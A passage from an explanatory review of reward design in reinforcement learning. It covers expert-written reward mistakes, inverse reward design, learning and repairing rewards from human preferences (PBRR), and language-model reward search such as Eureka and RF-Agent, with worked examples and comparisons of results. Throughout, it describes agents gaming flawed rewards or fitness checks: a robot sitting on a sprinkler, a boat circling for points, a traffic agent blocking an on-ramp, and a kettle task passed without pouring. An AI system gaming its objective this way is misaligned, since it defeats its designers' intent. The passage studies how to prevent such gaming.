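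But the threshold is only four steps per 200-step episode, and a discarded reward needed to win with just one of three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues averaged the scores across the algorithms, the share fell to 46 percent (11 of 24). The test also leaves out the participant's own algorithm, so its results can't separate a reward that suited that algorithm from one that was a poor choice. The calculation of best policies has neither problem, so the 53 percent is the stronger finding.

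### Rating moments instead of adding them up

Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and 83 percent described rating the states. One gave 1 to the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being both. The other two states got values in between, for a reward of [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. This ranking is reasonable, but the algorithm adds up the rewards over time. The agent can collect 0.3 per step by standing at the water, and the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking indefinitely.

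The same mistake is easy to make in a task that ends on success. Suppose finishing pays 1, and the designer gives 0.02 per step for standing next to the goal, because that is a good place to be. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting there forever returns 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, twice as much as finishing at once. In general, waiting wins if

reward for waiting > (1 − γ) × reward for finishing.

The limit here is 0.01 when gamma is 0.99 and 0.1 when gamma is 0.9. A reward of 0.02 is therefore safe at 0.9 but misspecified at 0.99. If a designer tests it at 0.9 and then raises gamma to 0.99 so that the agent gives more weight to later rewards, the reward becomes misspecified even though its value hasn't changed.

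The distance between food and water matters in a similar way. Another participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which was correct when food and water were in adjacent corners (three steps apart in the smaller grid) but not when they were in opposite corners (nine steps apart). An agent that stands at the water gets a reward of about 0.5 per step. Suppose it instead walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to drink, turning round early if it gets thirsty on the way. By a rough calculation, this averages about 0.62 per step when the walk is three steps long. When the walk is nine steps long, the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food on about 61 percent of trips, and the average drops to about 0.39.

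Only 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. The participant who submitted this reward was one of them, and had said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", so knowing the principle evidently wasn't enough to apply it. The best reward found by Singh and colleagues avoids this problem because both of its values for being hungry are negative, so an agent can't accumulate reward by waiting while hungry. But negative values are risky in tasks that can end in failure, as with the spacecraft that gained by diving.

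Judging a finished reward is also hard. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of Hungry-Thirsty rewards. From the rewards alone, the practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also received a ranking of 12 recorded episodes from best to worst. When the program also showed how closely each reward's returns matched that ranking, measured by a version of Kendall's tau, they chose correctly 93 percent of the time.

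The score uses total reward, so it can expose mistakes that ratings of single states miss. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a driving reward gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Each value looks sensible, but a driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks that driver above a parked car, which most people would not do. The study was small, and its ranking came from the task metric rather than a real expert, whose ranking would take time to collect and might contain errors.

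### Is it enough for a reward to suit one learner?

A company that trains one robot with one algorithm may not care how its reward would perform with another algorithm. Singh and colleagues' definition supports this view because it makes the optimal reward depend on the agent. Booth and colleagues partly agree. They advise designers to define one reward that states the task and a second that is treated as a setting of the learner and tuned like the learning rate. Overfitting the second reward does no harm as long as the designer judges results by the task metric and the learner and its environment stay the same.

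The training setup and the environment both tend to change, however. A team may switch algorithms, adjust the discount factor or train for longer, and any of these can undo the reward's tuning. A change of environment may matter less if the reward's terms are general. In a grid with a dark room, Sorg and colleagues tuned a reward that steered an agent away from places where its predictions were often wrong. They then moved the same agent to a grid with a strong fan, where it ate 7.8 worms per 100 steps with that reward, 8.1 with a reward tuned in the new grid and 3.4 with the designer's original reward. Many of the experts' rewards in Hungry-Thirsty, by contrast, failed when the food moved to the opposite corner.

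Tuning a reward to one learning algorithm also distorts research. Suppose a team tunes a reward with its full algorithm, then removes a component to see whether it helped. If performance drops, the component may have been useful, or the reward may only have suited the algorithm that included it. The same caution applies when a hand-designed reward serves as a baseline for automated methods, since it may also have been tuned to one algorithm.

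The argument about a single learner also applies only to correct rewards that suit some learners better than others, not to a reward whose best policy is to stand at the water. That fault may stay hidden while the learner is weak, since an agent with a low discount factor or little training might still eat regularly.

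## The case for repairing a reward from human judgements

Many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote rewards that failed when the food and water were further apart. People who favour repair expect such mistakes however carefully designers work. They treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not a definition of it, and look for more evidence in people's judgements of behaviour. People can usually recognise a good backflip on video even if they couldn't write a formula for it. Rankings of whole episodes also helped the practitioners in Muslimani and colleagues' study choose between rewards.

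### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, whose robot has to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She rewards it for arriving quickly and penalises grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight through it.

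Alice's training map contained no lava, so a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. Her choice of reward therefore gives no information about how bad lava is. Inverse reward design formalises this reasoning. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to a high true return in the training environment, and it infers which true rewards would have made the written reward a sensible choice.

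Suppose the true return is a weighted sum of features of a route, such as the number of steps and the number of lava squares. Write w for a candidate set of true weights, and φ for the average feature counts when the robot follows Alice's reward on the training map. The probability of each candidate is then

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the candidate's probability before anyone sees Alice's reward, w·φ is the true return of the robot's training behaviour if w is right, and β is larger for a more skilful designer. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Dividing by Z(w) prevents a candidate from getting a high probability just because it gives every behaviour a high return.

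For example, suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and two candidates are equally likely. In one, lava adds no penalty, and in the other it adds 6. The training routes crossed no lava, so both candidates remain equally likely. On a new map, the direct route takes five steps, one of them on lava, and a detour takes nine.

| Route | Return if lava costs nothing | Return if lava costs 6 | Average | Worst case |
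|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −5 | −11 | −8 | −11 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that maximised average return would drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make it choose the route with the highest worst-case return, so it drives around the lava.

In their simulations, this cautious robot avoided lava much better than one that followed the reward literally, even when it saw only 50 raw measurements per square and had no lava detector. Both robots did worse when a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets first labelled every square. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to use a weighted sum of the raw measurements to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels.

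The robot's caution also makes it avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method needs a list of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test it with human designers. It also assumes that the written reward works in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states explicitly. The boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon in the same game it had trained on, so inverse reward design would count the circling as evidence of what the designer wanted, and correcting that kind of mistake takes new information from a person.

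### Learning a reward from comparisons

One way to get that information is to ignore the written reward and ask people which of two behaviours they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and trained a neural network to predict their choices. The network assigns a reward to each step. If these rewards add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers the first clip as

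P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The predicted probability that a person will choose one clip over the other depends only on the difference between the clips' total predicted rewards. Equal totals give each clip 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual choice. If the model gave a clip 73 percent, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose that clip and 1.31 if they chose the other, and training changes the predicted rewards more in the second case.

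Adding the same amount to both totals leaves every probability unchanged, so the data can't determine the reward's absolute level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a learned reward by its predictions on new comparisons and by the behaviour it produces, not by its raw scores.

The agent trains on the predicted rewards while people keep comparing clips of its latest behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. They used about 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task. People took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

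Human judgements are harder to collect when the behaviour takes longer to watch or only an expert can judge it. A set of 1,000 clips makes 499,500 pairs, too many for people to label, so designers limit the number of comparisons. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces human labellers with vision-language models, which process both images and text. This saves human time, but the learned reward depends on how accurate the models' labels are.

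### Correcting only the mistakes

Learning from scratch discards whatever the designer got right. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose, keeps the written reward and learns a correction, g:

repaired reward(s, a, s′) = proxy reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The correction, g, depends on the transition (the state, the action and the next state). A neural network computes g, which starts at zero. If the proxy is badly wrong about only a few transitions, learning g should take fewer labels than learning a whole reward.

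Each round of repair has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Record k episodes from this policy and k from a reference policy, such as an old controller or a policy trained on a few demonstrations.
3. Ask which episode is better in each of the k² pairs that contain one episode from each policy.
4. Fit g again to all the labels collected so far.

Even a poor reference policy provides a contrast that can expose what is wrong with the current policy, whereas two episodes from an agent that always exploits the same loophole may look much alike.

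To fit g, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues divide the labelled pairs into those that the original proxy ranks the same way as the person (agreed pairs) and those that it doesn't (disputed pairs). Writing g(τ) for the discounted sum of corrections over an episode τ, they minimise

L = L_pref + λ₁ × average over agreed pairs of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ × average over disputed pairs of g(τ_preferred)².

L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss for the repaired reward, so minimizing it fits g to make that reward match people's choices. The λ₁ term discourages changes to the rewards of episodes in agreed pairs, and the λ₂ term does the same for the preferred episode in a disputed pair.

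Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 10 to a bad episode and 4 to the one that the person preferred. Raising the preferred episode's reward by 7 or lowering the bad episode's by 7 would put them in the right order. If this is the only disputed pair, raising the reward adds 49 to the average that λ₂ multiplies, while lowering it adds nothing. The loss therefore favours lowering the bad episode's reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this design because most known cases of reward hacking involve transitions that earn too much.

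They set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of agreed pairs, so the penalties weaken as labels accumulate. If the proxy's main fault is too little reward for something good, enough labels can still raise that reward.

### Repairing the tomato-watering reward

One test task is a small grid in which a robot has to water tomatoes. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The proxy also rewards standing on a sprinkler square, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The best policy under the proxy is to go to the sprinkler and stay there. The reference policy waters only three tomatoes.

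As an example of one repair, suppose that each tomato watered and each step on the sprinkler earns a reward of 1, without discounting. The robot waters one tomato on its way and spends 80 steps on the sprinkler, so its episode scores 81 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The reference episode scores 3 under both. A judge who knows the true reward prefers the reference episode, which has the lower proxy score, so the pair is disputed.

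The λ₂ term discourages raising the reward for the reference policy's three tomatoes, so g has to lower the reward for the sprinkler episode. The sprinkler step occurs 80 times in that episode, so changing its reward is the easiest way to change the total. A correction of −1 per sprinkler step reduces the total from 81 to 1, below the reference policy's 3. The other tomatoes keep their original reward, so a new policy trained on the repaired reward is rewarded for watering all of them, including those that neither policy visited.

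Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also describe how other methods failed on this grid. When g was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, it raised the reward for the reference policy's tomatoes, and the robot went to them without exploring the rest. After 1,800 labels, a reward function learned from scratch rewarded the robot whenever it entered a tomato square, because the judge had always preferred episodes with more tomatoes. The robot then stayed on one tomato square and collected the reward repeatedly. Learning from human preferences can therefore produce a new misspecified reward.

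### Results on four simulated tasks

The tests used four tasks from a benchmark that Pan and colleagues assembled to study how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable.

| Task | Behaviour under the flawed reward | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money | 1,521 |
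| Motorway traffic | Blocks the on-ramp so that other cars go faster | 361 |
| Tomato watering | Stays on the sprinkler | 361 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five other methods. Two learned a reward from scratch, two learned a correction in other ways, and one collected no labels and trained on the flawed reward with a penalty for deviating from the reference policy. After two rounds of repair, PBRR had a clearly higher true return than all five in every task except traffic, where it matched ordinary preference learning from scratch. By the end of training, it matched or beat every method in all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policies.

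The main results average only three runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more runs for PBRR and the four other methods that used labels, but these covered fewer rounds in every task except tomato watering. In all tasks but traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each of these methods in at least one round, which is a lenient standard when there are several rounds. No other method was significantly better than PBRR in any task after labelling began.

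The traffic task provides the weakest support for PBRR. Ordinary preference learning matched it after two rounds, and a version with an exploration bonus needed only one. Another correction method was as efficient as PBRR when it used PBRR's loss, so comparing the current policy with the reference policy gave no clear advantage in this task.

A repaired reward may also stop working if training continues for longer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards for more steps than they had used during repair. Results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in insulin dosing. They therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during repair. This restriction is serious because the decline in insulin dosing suggests that the repaired reward still contained a fault that the agent hadn't found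 during repair.

PBRR worked about as well with a random reference policy as with the usual one. It needed a proxy reward with some relevant information, and failed on the tomato grid when the proxy was a random neural network. PBRR could also repair several other proxies that gave too little reward for good behaviour, although the tomato task then took more labels.

### What the proofs cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, PBRR's total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows no faster than roughly √T. With a hundred times as many rounds, the upper bound on the average shortfall per round would therefore fall to about a tenth. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

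It also requires a version of PBRR that the main experiments didn't use. That version keeps track of every policy that could still be the best, given the labels so far. It compares the current policy with the reference policy unless comparing two others from this set would be much more informative. Finding this set is impractical with neural networks, so the main experiments always compared the current policy with the reference policy.

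The exploring version ran on three tiny artificial problems with six states each, and its shortfall grew more slowly than √T in the second half of training. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to assume less uncertainty than the theorem prescribes, because with too much uncertainty the algorithm never ruled out any policy.

A separate proof shows that, in the version without extra exploration, if the policy trained on the repaired reward stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee is weak when the reference policy is random. The proof also assumes error-free labels based on how far each decision falls short of the best one, whereas the experiments used noisy labels based on total reward.

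Even if those assumptions hold, repair can stop before it finds the best policy. Suppose an agent makes one choice among four options, and the reference policy always picks C:

| Option | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 6 |

The agent first picks A. The judge prefers C to A, so the repair lowers A's reward below C's, and the agent moves to D. The judge prefers D to C, as the proxy does, so nothing changes. The proxy undervalues B, the best option, and neither policy ever chooses it. If B's true reward were 1, that single correction would lead the agent to the best option.

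### How much depends on the judge

All the labels in the PBRR experiments came from a program that knew the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting so many labels from experts would have cost too much. One round of the pandemic task has 6,241 pairs, which would take nearly nine hours to label even at five seconds each, and comparing two complete pandemic policies would surely take longer than five seconds. However, those pairs come from only 158 episodes. An expert who could rank the episodes consistently could label every pair with far fewer judgements.

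The simulated labels included random errors. On the tomato grid, making the labels slightly noisier had no effect, but performance fell when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise setting. At the doubled setting, a pair that the judge had labelled correctly 90 percent of the time would be labelled correctly only 75 percent of the time.

Human mistakes can be systematic as well as random. The tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler square, so a person who saw only what the robot sees might consistently prefer the sprinkler episode. More labels from that person would then confirm the fault. The simulated judge couldn't make this mistake because it had access to the true reward.

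*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test with people. Its method, residual reward modelling, also adds a learned correction to a written reward, but it uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and compares clips of the agent's own behaviour, without a reference policy. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons for a task where a simulated robot arm had to open a window. The arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, an established method that learns from preferences alone. The volunteers could see each clip's total reward, so their answers don't show how well people judge without that help.

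Simulated labels allowed tests with more errors. In a button-pressing task with 10 percent of labels wrong, the arm succeeded 98.8 percent of the time with a hand-written reward plus a learned correction, and 16 percent with preferences alone. With 15 percent of labels wrong, the success rates fell to 46 and 2.3 percent. Keeping the hand-written reward made training much less sensitive to random labeling mistakes, but they still reduced performance.

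When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried residual reward modelling on the tomato grid, it did poorly. The robot kept heading for the sprinkler, so the judge saw only episodes from that part of the grid. Some of these episodes included more of the tomatoes along the way, and the correction raised the reward for those tomatoes, giving the robot even less reason to go elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the method works on robot arms because the written rewards there already lead to useful progress. The correction is also limited to between −1 and 1 per step, so it could leave large errors in place without the rescaling that Cao and colleagues apply to large written rewards.

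### When neither policy ever succeeds

PBRR learns from differences between two policies, but in a very sparse task both may fail every time. Suppose a DoorKey agent earns a bonus for opening the door, so it opens and closes the door all episode, while a random reference policy wanders around the first room. Neither reaches the goal, so both score zero on the task metric. If the Bradley-Terry formula generates the labels from those scores, each label is random, with a 50% chance of favoring either policy.

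A judge who can declare a tie gives slightly more information. After a tie, PBRR pushes the two repaired returns towards equality, which may remove the bonus for the door. The reward would then be correct again but as sparse as before, and further ties wouldn't help the agent find the goal. Christiano and colleagues had the same difficulty in Atari games with sparse rewards, where both clips often scored zero. They report that ties still provide useful information as long as they aren't too common.

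A person can judge progress as well as success. They can see that an agent holding the key in front of the locked door is closer to the goal than one spinning in a corner, so their preferences produce a dense reward. Christiano and colleagues found that training on human feedback sometimes led to better results than training on the task's own reward, and they suggest that people may have provided a better-shaped reward.

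Judging progress works only if the agent's attempts differ in useful ways. Cao and colleagues trained an arm in simulation to pick up a block and carry it to a target, using simulated preferences that favoured attempts that got closer. They then tested the policies on a physical robot. With preferences alone, the arm never succeeded after 800,000 training steps. When they added a written reward for moving the hand towards the block, the arm still failed every attempt at 400,000 steps, but succeeded in 85 percent of attempts at 600,000 and 95 percent at 800,000. The written reward probably helped by bringing the hand to the block, where comparisons could separate better attempts from worse ones.

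Judging progress also brings back the risks of partial credit. If a person always prefers the clip in which the robot is nearer the door, the learned reward may give it credit for waiting by the door instead of going through.

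## The case for letting a language model write and search for rewards

Repairing a reward takes hours of human judgement, and designing one by hand takes many rounds of editing and retraining. Some researchers would give most of this work to a language model. A dense reward for a simulated robot is usually a short program that turns positions, angles and speeds into a number, so designing one can be treated as a search for a program that trains a good policy. A language model can write and revise more of these programs than a person can. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four rewards each, while the systems in this section train policies on dozens or hundreds.

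In this field, researchers call the task metric the fitness function. Write F for it, and A(R) for the policy that the learning algorithm produces from a reward program R. The search looks for

R* = the program R with the highest F(A(R)).

This resembles Singh and colleagues' definition of an optimal reward, but the search is over all the programs a language model might write rather than over a small table of values.

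### Writing, training and revising in batches

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, introduced the procedure that most later systems modify. Their system, Eureka, works in rounds:

1. Give GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent observes. Ask for a Python function that returns the total reward and the value of each component.
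2. Sample 16 such programs independently.
3. Train one policy on each program that runs, and score each policy with the fitness function.
4. Take the program with the highest score and summarise how its components and its fitness changed during training.
5. Give GPT-4 that program and summary, ask for 16 revised versions, and return to step 3.

A search lasts five rounds and produces 16 programs per round, or 80 in total. Ma and colleagues ran five searches, or 400 programs, per task. Sampling in batches also protects against faulty code. If half of all programs crashed, all 16 programs in a batch would crash in only about one of every 65,000 batches.

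The summary in step 4 helps GPT-4 work out why a reward failed. According to the accompanying instructions, the agent can't optimise a component as written if it barely changes during training, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. When Ma and colleagues left out the component values and supplied only the fitness scores, average performance on nine tasks fell by 28.6 percent. Two rounds of 16 programs also beat a single round of 32, so revision worked better than writing more first drafts.

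One example is a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. The first version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so keeping the fingers away increased the reward. The revised version rewards closeness instead and penalizes spinning the object too fast. But at speeds above 0.5, the penalty is 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which shrinks as the speed rises. It is about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 and 0.001 at 1.5, so it barely discourages the fastest spins. Advocates like rewards written as code because people can read them, and reading this code does reveal a mistake. But the search would still keep the program if the resulting policy scored well.

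### Eureka against the benchmark authors' rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks. Nine came from Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel, and included running, hovering and opening a cabinet. The other 20 came from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark in which two robot hands pass objects, open bottles or stack blocks. The benchmarks' designers had written a dense reward for each task and tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit those rewards.

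Eureka's rewards matched or beat the hand-designed ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, and did worse on the other five. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83 percent of tasks, but that figure appears to include ties, since 24 of 29 is 83 percent. The average improvement was 52 percent, on a scale where 0 is the score from training on the fitness function itself and 1 is the score from the hand-designed reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 so that extreme results wouldn't dominate the average.

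Eureka can also start from a hand-designed reward. When Ma and colleagues tried this on several two-handed tasks, the resulting reward beat, on every task, both the hand-designed one and the one Eureka wrote without it. They suggest that people know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them.

Ma and colleagues needed a curriculum as well as a good reward for their hardest task, in which a simulated hand had to spin a pen continuously. When they trained the hand on the full task from scratch, it didn't complete a single spin. It succeeded after they trained it first to turn the pen to random orientations and then to follow the sequence of orientations that make up a spin, using the same Eureka reward in both stages.

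### Keeping more of the search history

After each round, Eureka passes on only the best program from that round. If all 16 revisions are worse than the program they came from, the next round still starts from the best of the 16. Three systems from 2026 try to keep good ideas from being lost this way.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, organise the search as a tree. Each node holds a reward program, the idea behind it and its training results, and its children are revisions of it. To choose which node to revise next, their system, RF-Agent, starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest priority:

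priority = value + λ × (√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + estimate).

The value depends on the scores of the program and its descendants, rescaled from 0 to 1. N is the number of visits to a node, so the square root favours programs the search has rarely tried. The estimate is the language model's judgement of how well the reward matches the way an expert would do the task. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily towards zero.

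Suppose a parent has 16 visits. One child has a value of 1 and eight visits, and another has a value of 0.4 and one visit. If their estimates are equal, the formula at first gives 1.35 for the weaker child and 1.34 for the stronger one. Once λ has fallen to 0.1, it gives 0.64 for the weaker child and 1.08 for the stronger one. A program with a poor first score can therefore be selected early in the search, when it might be one revision away from working.

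The language model writes eight new programs from the chosen node. Some change the components or their weights, others borrow from high-scoring programs elsewhere in the tree, and one must differ in structure from the programs already there. On two tasks, a version that could only modify the current program scored 16 to 18 percent lower than the full system.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reusable reward components, such as a term for speed or for grip, instead of whole reward programs. It builds each reward as a weighted sum of these components. The weights come partly from the language model and partly from the correlation between a component's value and the agent's performance during training. That correlation is weak evidence that a component helps, because a policy that improves for other reasons may also raise the component's value. If every new version of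 the pool scores too far below the best so far, MLREF returns to the previous pool.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best programs found so far and uses three prompts to generate new ones. An "Explorer" prompt asks for unusual reward terms, a "Guardian" prompt for cautious changes to the best program, and an "Evolver" prompt for combinations of two good programs. Each round produces 16 programs, mostly from the Explorer prompt at first and more from the other two as the search goes on.

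### How the scores compare

All three groups tested their systems on Isaac Gym tasks and reported an average on the same scale, where 0 is the score from training on the fitness function and 1 is the score from training on the hand-designed reward. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the rewards in their main comparison, Chang and colleagues used Qwen3-Max, and Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figures in brackets are calculated from the published scores and leave out the cabinet-opening task.

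| Source of the reward | GPT-4o, 7 tasks | Qwen3-Max, 6 tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 7 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness function ("sparse") | 0 | 0 | 0 (from another study) |
| Hand-designed | 1 | 1 | 1 (from another study) |
| Eureka | 2.00 (1.19) | 1.46 (1.13) | 2.14 (1.64) |
| RF-Agent | 2.68 (1.34) | 2.15 (1.26) | 2.62 (1.49) |
| R2E | – | 2.49 (1.36) | – |
| MLREF | – | – | 3.29 (1.56) |

Figures in the same column can be compared, except for the two borrowed baselines. Comparisons across columns are unreliable because the language models, tasks and training differed.

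The cabinet task has a large effect on the averages. In Gao and colleagues' test, the hand-designed reward opened the cabinet 11 percent of the time and the fitness function 4 percent. Because the scale divides by that 7-point gap, RF-Agent's success rate of 79 percent becomes a score of 10.7. Without the cabinet, the systems' lead over hand-designed rewards in the first two columns shrinks to between 13 and 36 percent, which is still consistent but much smaller than an average of 2 or more suggests.

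The third column can't be used to compare the systems with people. Liu and colleagues took the two baselines from Gao and colleagues' results but trained their own final policies for 20,000 epochs, or rounds of updates. In their test, all three systems scored above 12 at teaching Ant, a four-legged robot, to run. In Gao and colleagues' test, Eureka scored 5.8 on this task, RF-Agent 7.1 and the hand-designed reward 6.8. Longer training probably explains much of the increase, and it might have raised the hand-designed reward's score too. MLREF also leads Eureka in this column only because of the cabinet task. Without it, Eureka is slightly ahead.

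The results on two-handed tasks are also mixed. Gao and colleagues used a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, for ten of these tasks. On tasks such as stacking blocks and opening a bottle, Eureka reached less than half of the hand-designed rewards' success rate, while RF-Agent matched or slightly beat the hand-designed rewards. Chang and colleagues report that R2E had the highest average success rate on all eight of their two-handed tasks. In Liu and colleagues' test of ten tasks, MLREF averaged 71 percent, Eureka 66 percent and RF-Agent 65 percent, but MLREF came first on only two tasks. Each new system did best on average in its own designers' test, and RF-Agent's clear lead over Eureka disappeared when Liu and colleagues, who designed neither system, tested both.

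The choice of language model matters at least as much as the search method. On the Isaac Gym tasks, Eureka averaged 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini, well below the hand-designed rewards, and 2.00 with GPT-4o. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o in MLREF, average performance on three tasks fell to 41 percent of its earlier level. Removing the pool of components instead reduced it only to 73 percent. The same search should therefore find better rewards as language models improve.

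### What the fitness function can and can't catch

With a sound fitness function, the search can reject a misspecified reward even if nobody notices the loophole. For example, if a candidate reward for DoorKey led the agent to open and close the door until time ran out, the policy's fitness would be zero and the search would drop that reward.

A measure of success that is too sparse to train on can still help choose a reward, because the search uses it only to compare policies after they have trained on dense rewards. A designer who already has a trusted measure of success can therefore use the search to speed up learning.

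Any error in that measure also carries over into the search. In the Bi-DexHands kettle task, two hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the fitness function records a success when the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. RF-Agent scored 100 percent on this task in Liu and colleagues' test, which shows only that the spout came that close to the bucket. If the fitness function for CoastRunners were the game's score, the search would look for the reward that best taught the boat to circle in the lagoon.

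Some of the benchmark's task descriptions also contradict the fitness functions that score the tasks. In the description of DoorCloseOutward, the hands have to open a closed door, but the fitness function apparently counts a shut door as a success. A language model may follow the description when it writes its first rewards, but the search keeps the rewards that score well on the fitness function.

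A correct fitness function may also be too sparse to guide the search. If it measures only success and all 16 policies fail, every candidate scores zero and the search has no basis for choosing among them. GRPO has the same problem when every answer in a group is wrong. The language model can still use statistics on the reward's components, and RF-Agent adds the model's own estimate, but neither measures success. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that MLREF's results remain modest on sparse tasks such as stacking blocks, where its average success rate was 31 percent.

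Luck can also affect which reward Eureka chooses, because the search trains only one policy per candidate and the same reward can give quite different results from one run to the next. If 16 rewards were equally good and their scores varied normally with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 18 points above the true average. Ma and colleagues retrain five policies on the final reward before reporting its score. This removes the bias from the reported result, but the search may still have passed over a better reward.

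### Searching for behaviour that is hard to score

A fitness function for running might measure only speed, although the user may also care about how the robot moves. Ma and colleagues therefore had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe in ordinary language what to change. GPT-4 received these comments in place of the automatic summary and wrote one new reward per round. Most of the 20 students who compared the results preferred the new gait to the original Eureka policy's, even though it was slightly slower.

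Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the person with a vision-language model. Their system, the Reward Design Agent, splits an instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with a component for each subtask. After training, the model watches videos of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong. The system then revises the reward whose policy has the highest average score, without using the benchmark's measure of success to choose it.

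In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. Early in the search, the package reached the target, but the robot was leaning on it with its torso. The language model scored the subtask of placing both hands on the package at 0.5. It then rewrote the reward, multiplying the term for moving the package forward by the weaker of the two hands' contact signals, so that the term dropped to zero if either hand came off. Eureka's policy for the same task threw the package to the target, which passed the success test but did not follow the instruction.

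Lee and colleagues compared the systems on 12 tabletop tasks with a robot arm and four longer tasks with a humanoid. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated from 0 to 1 how well videos of the policies matched the instructions.

| Source of the reward | Tabletop: match with instructions | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: match with instructions | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only (sparse) | 0.28 | 17% | – | – |
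| Hand-designed | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | slightly above 42% |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |

These figures can't be compared with the Isaac Gym averages because the tasks and scale differ. In the table, both automated systems did clearly better than the hand-designed rewards. Feedback from the videos made little difference on the short tabletop tasks, but on the humanoid tasks it greatly improved how well the behaviour matched the instructions. However, the test favours the Reward Design Agent, because the system searches for policies that one vision-language model rates highly, and another such model then scores the results. The success rates don't depend on a model's ratings, and by that measure Eureka did slightly better on the humanoid tasks.

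*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) goes further by choosing among rewards without a fitness function. A user describes a behaviour, such as walking with a trot. The system stores every attempt, including failures, in a tree, along with a video model's comments on how the robot moved. Before each revision, it uses one prompt to propose a change, another to criticise the proposal, and a third to decide which earlier reward to revise and how. At the end, a model compares written descriptions of the policies and picks the policy that best fits the request.

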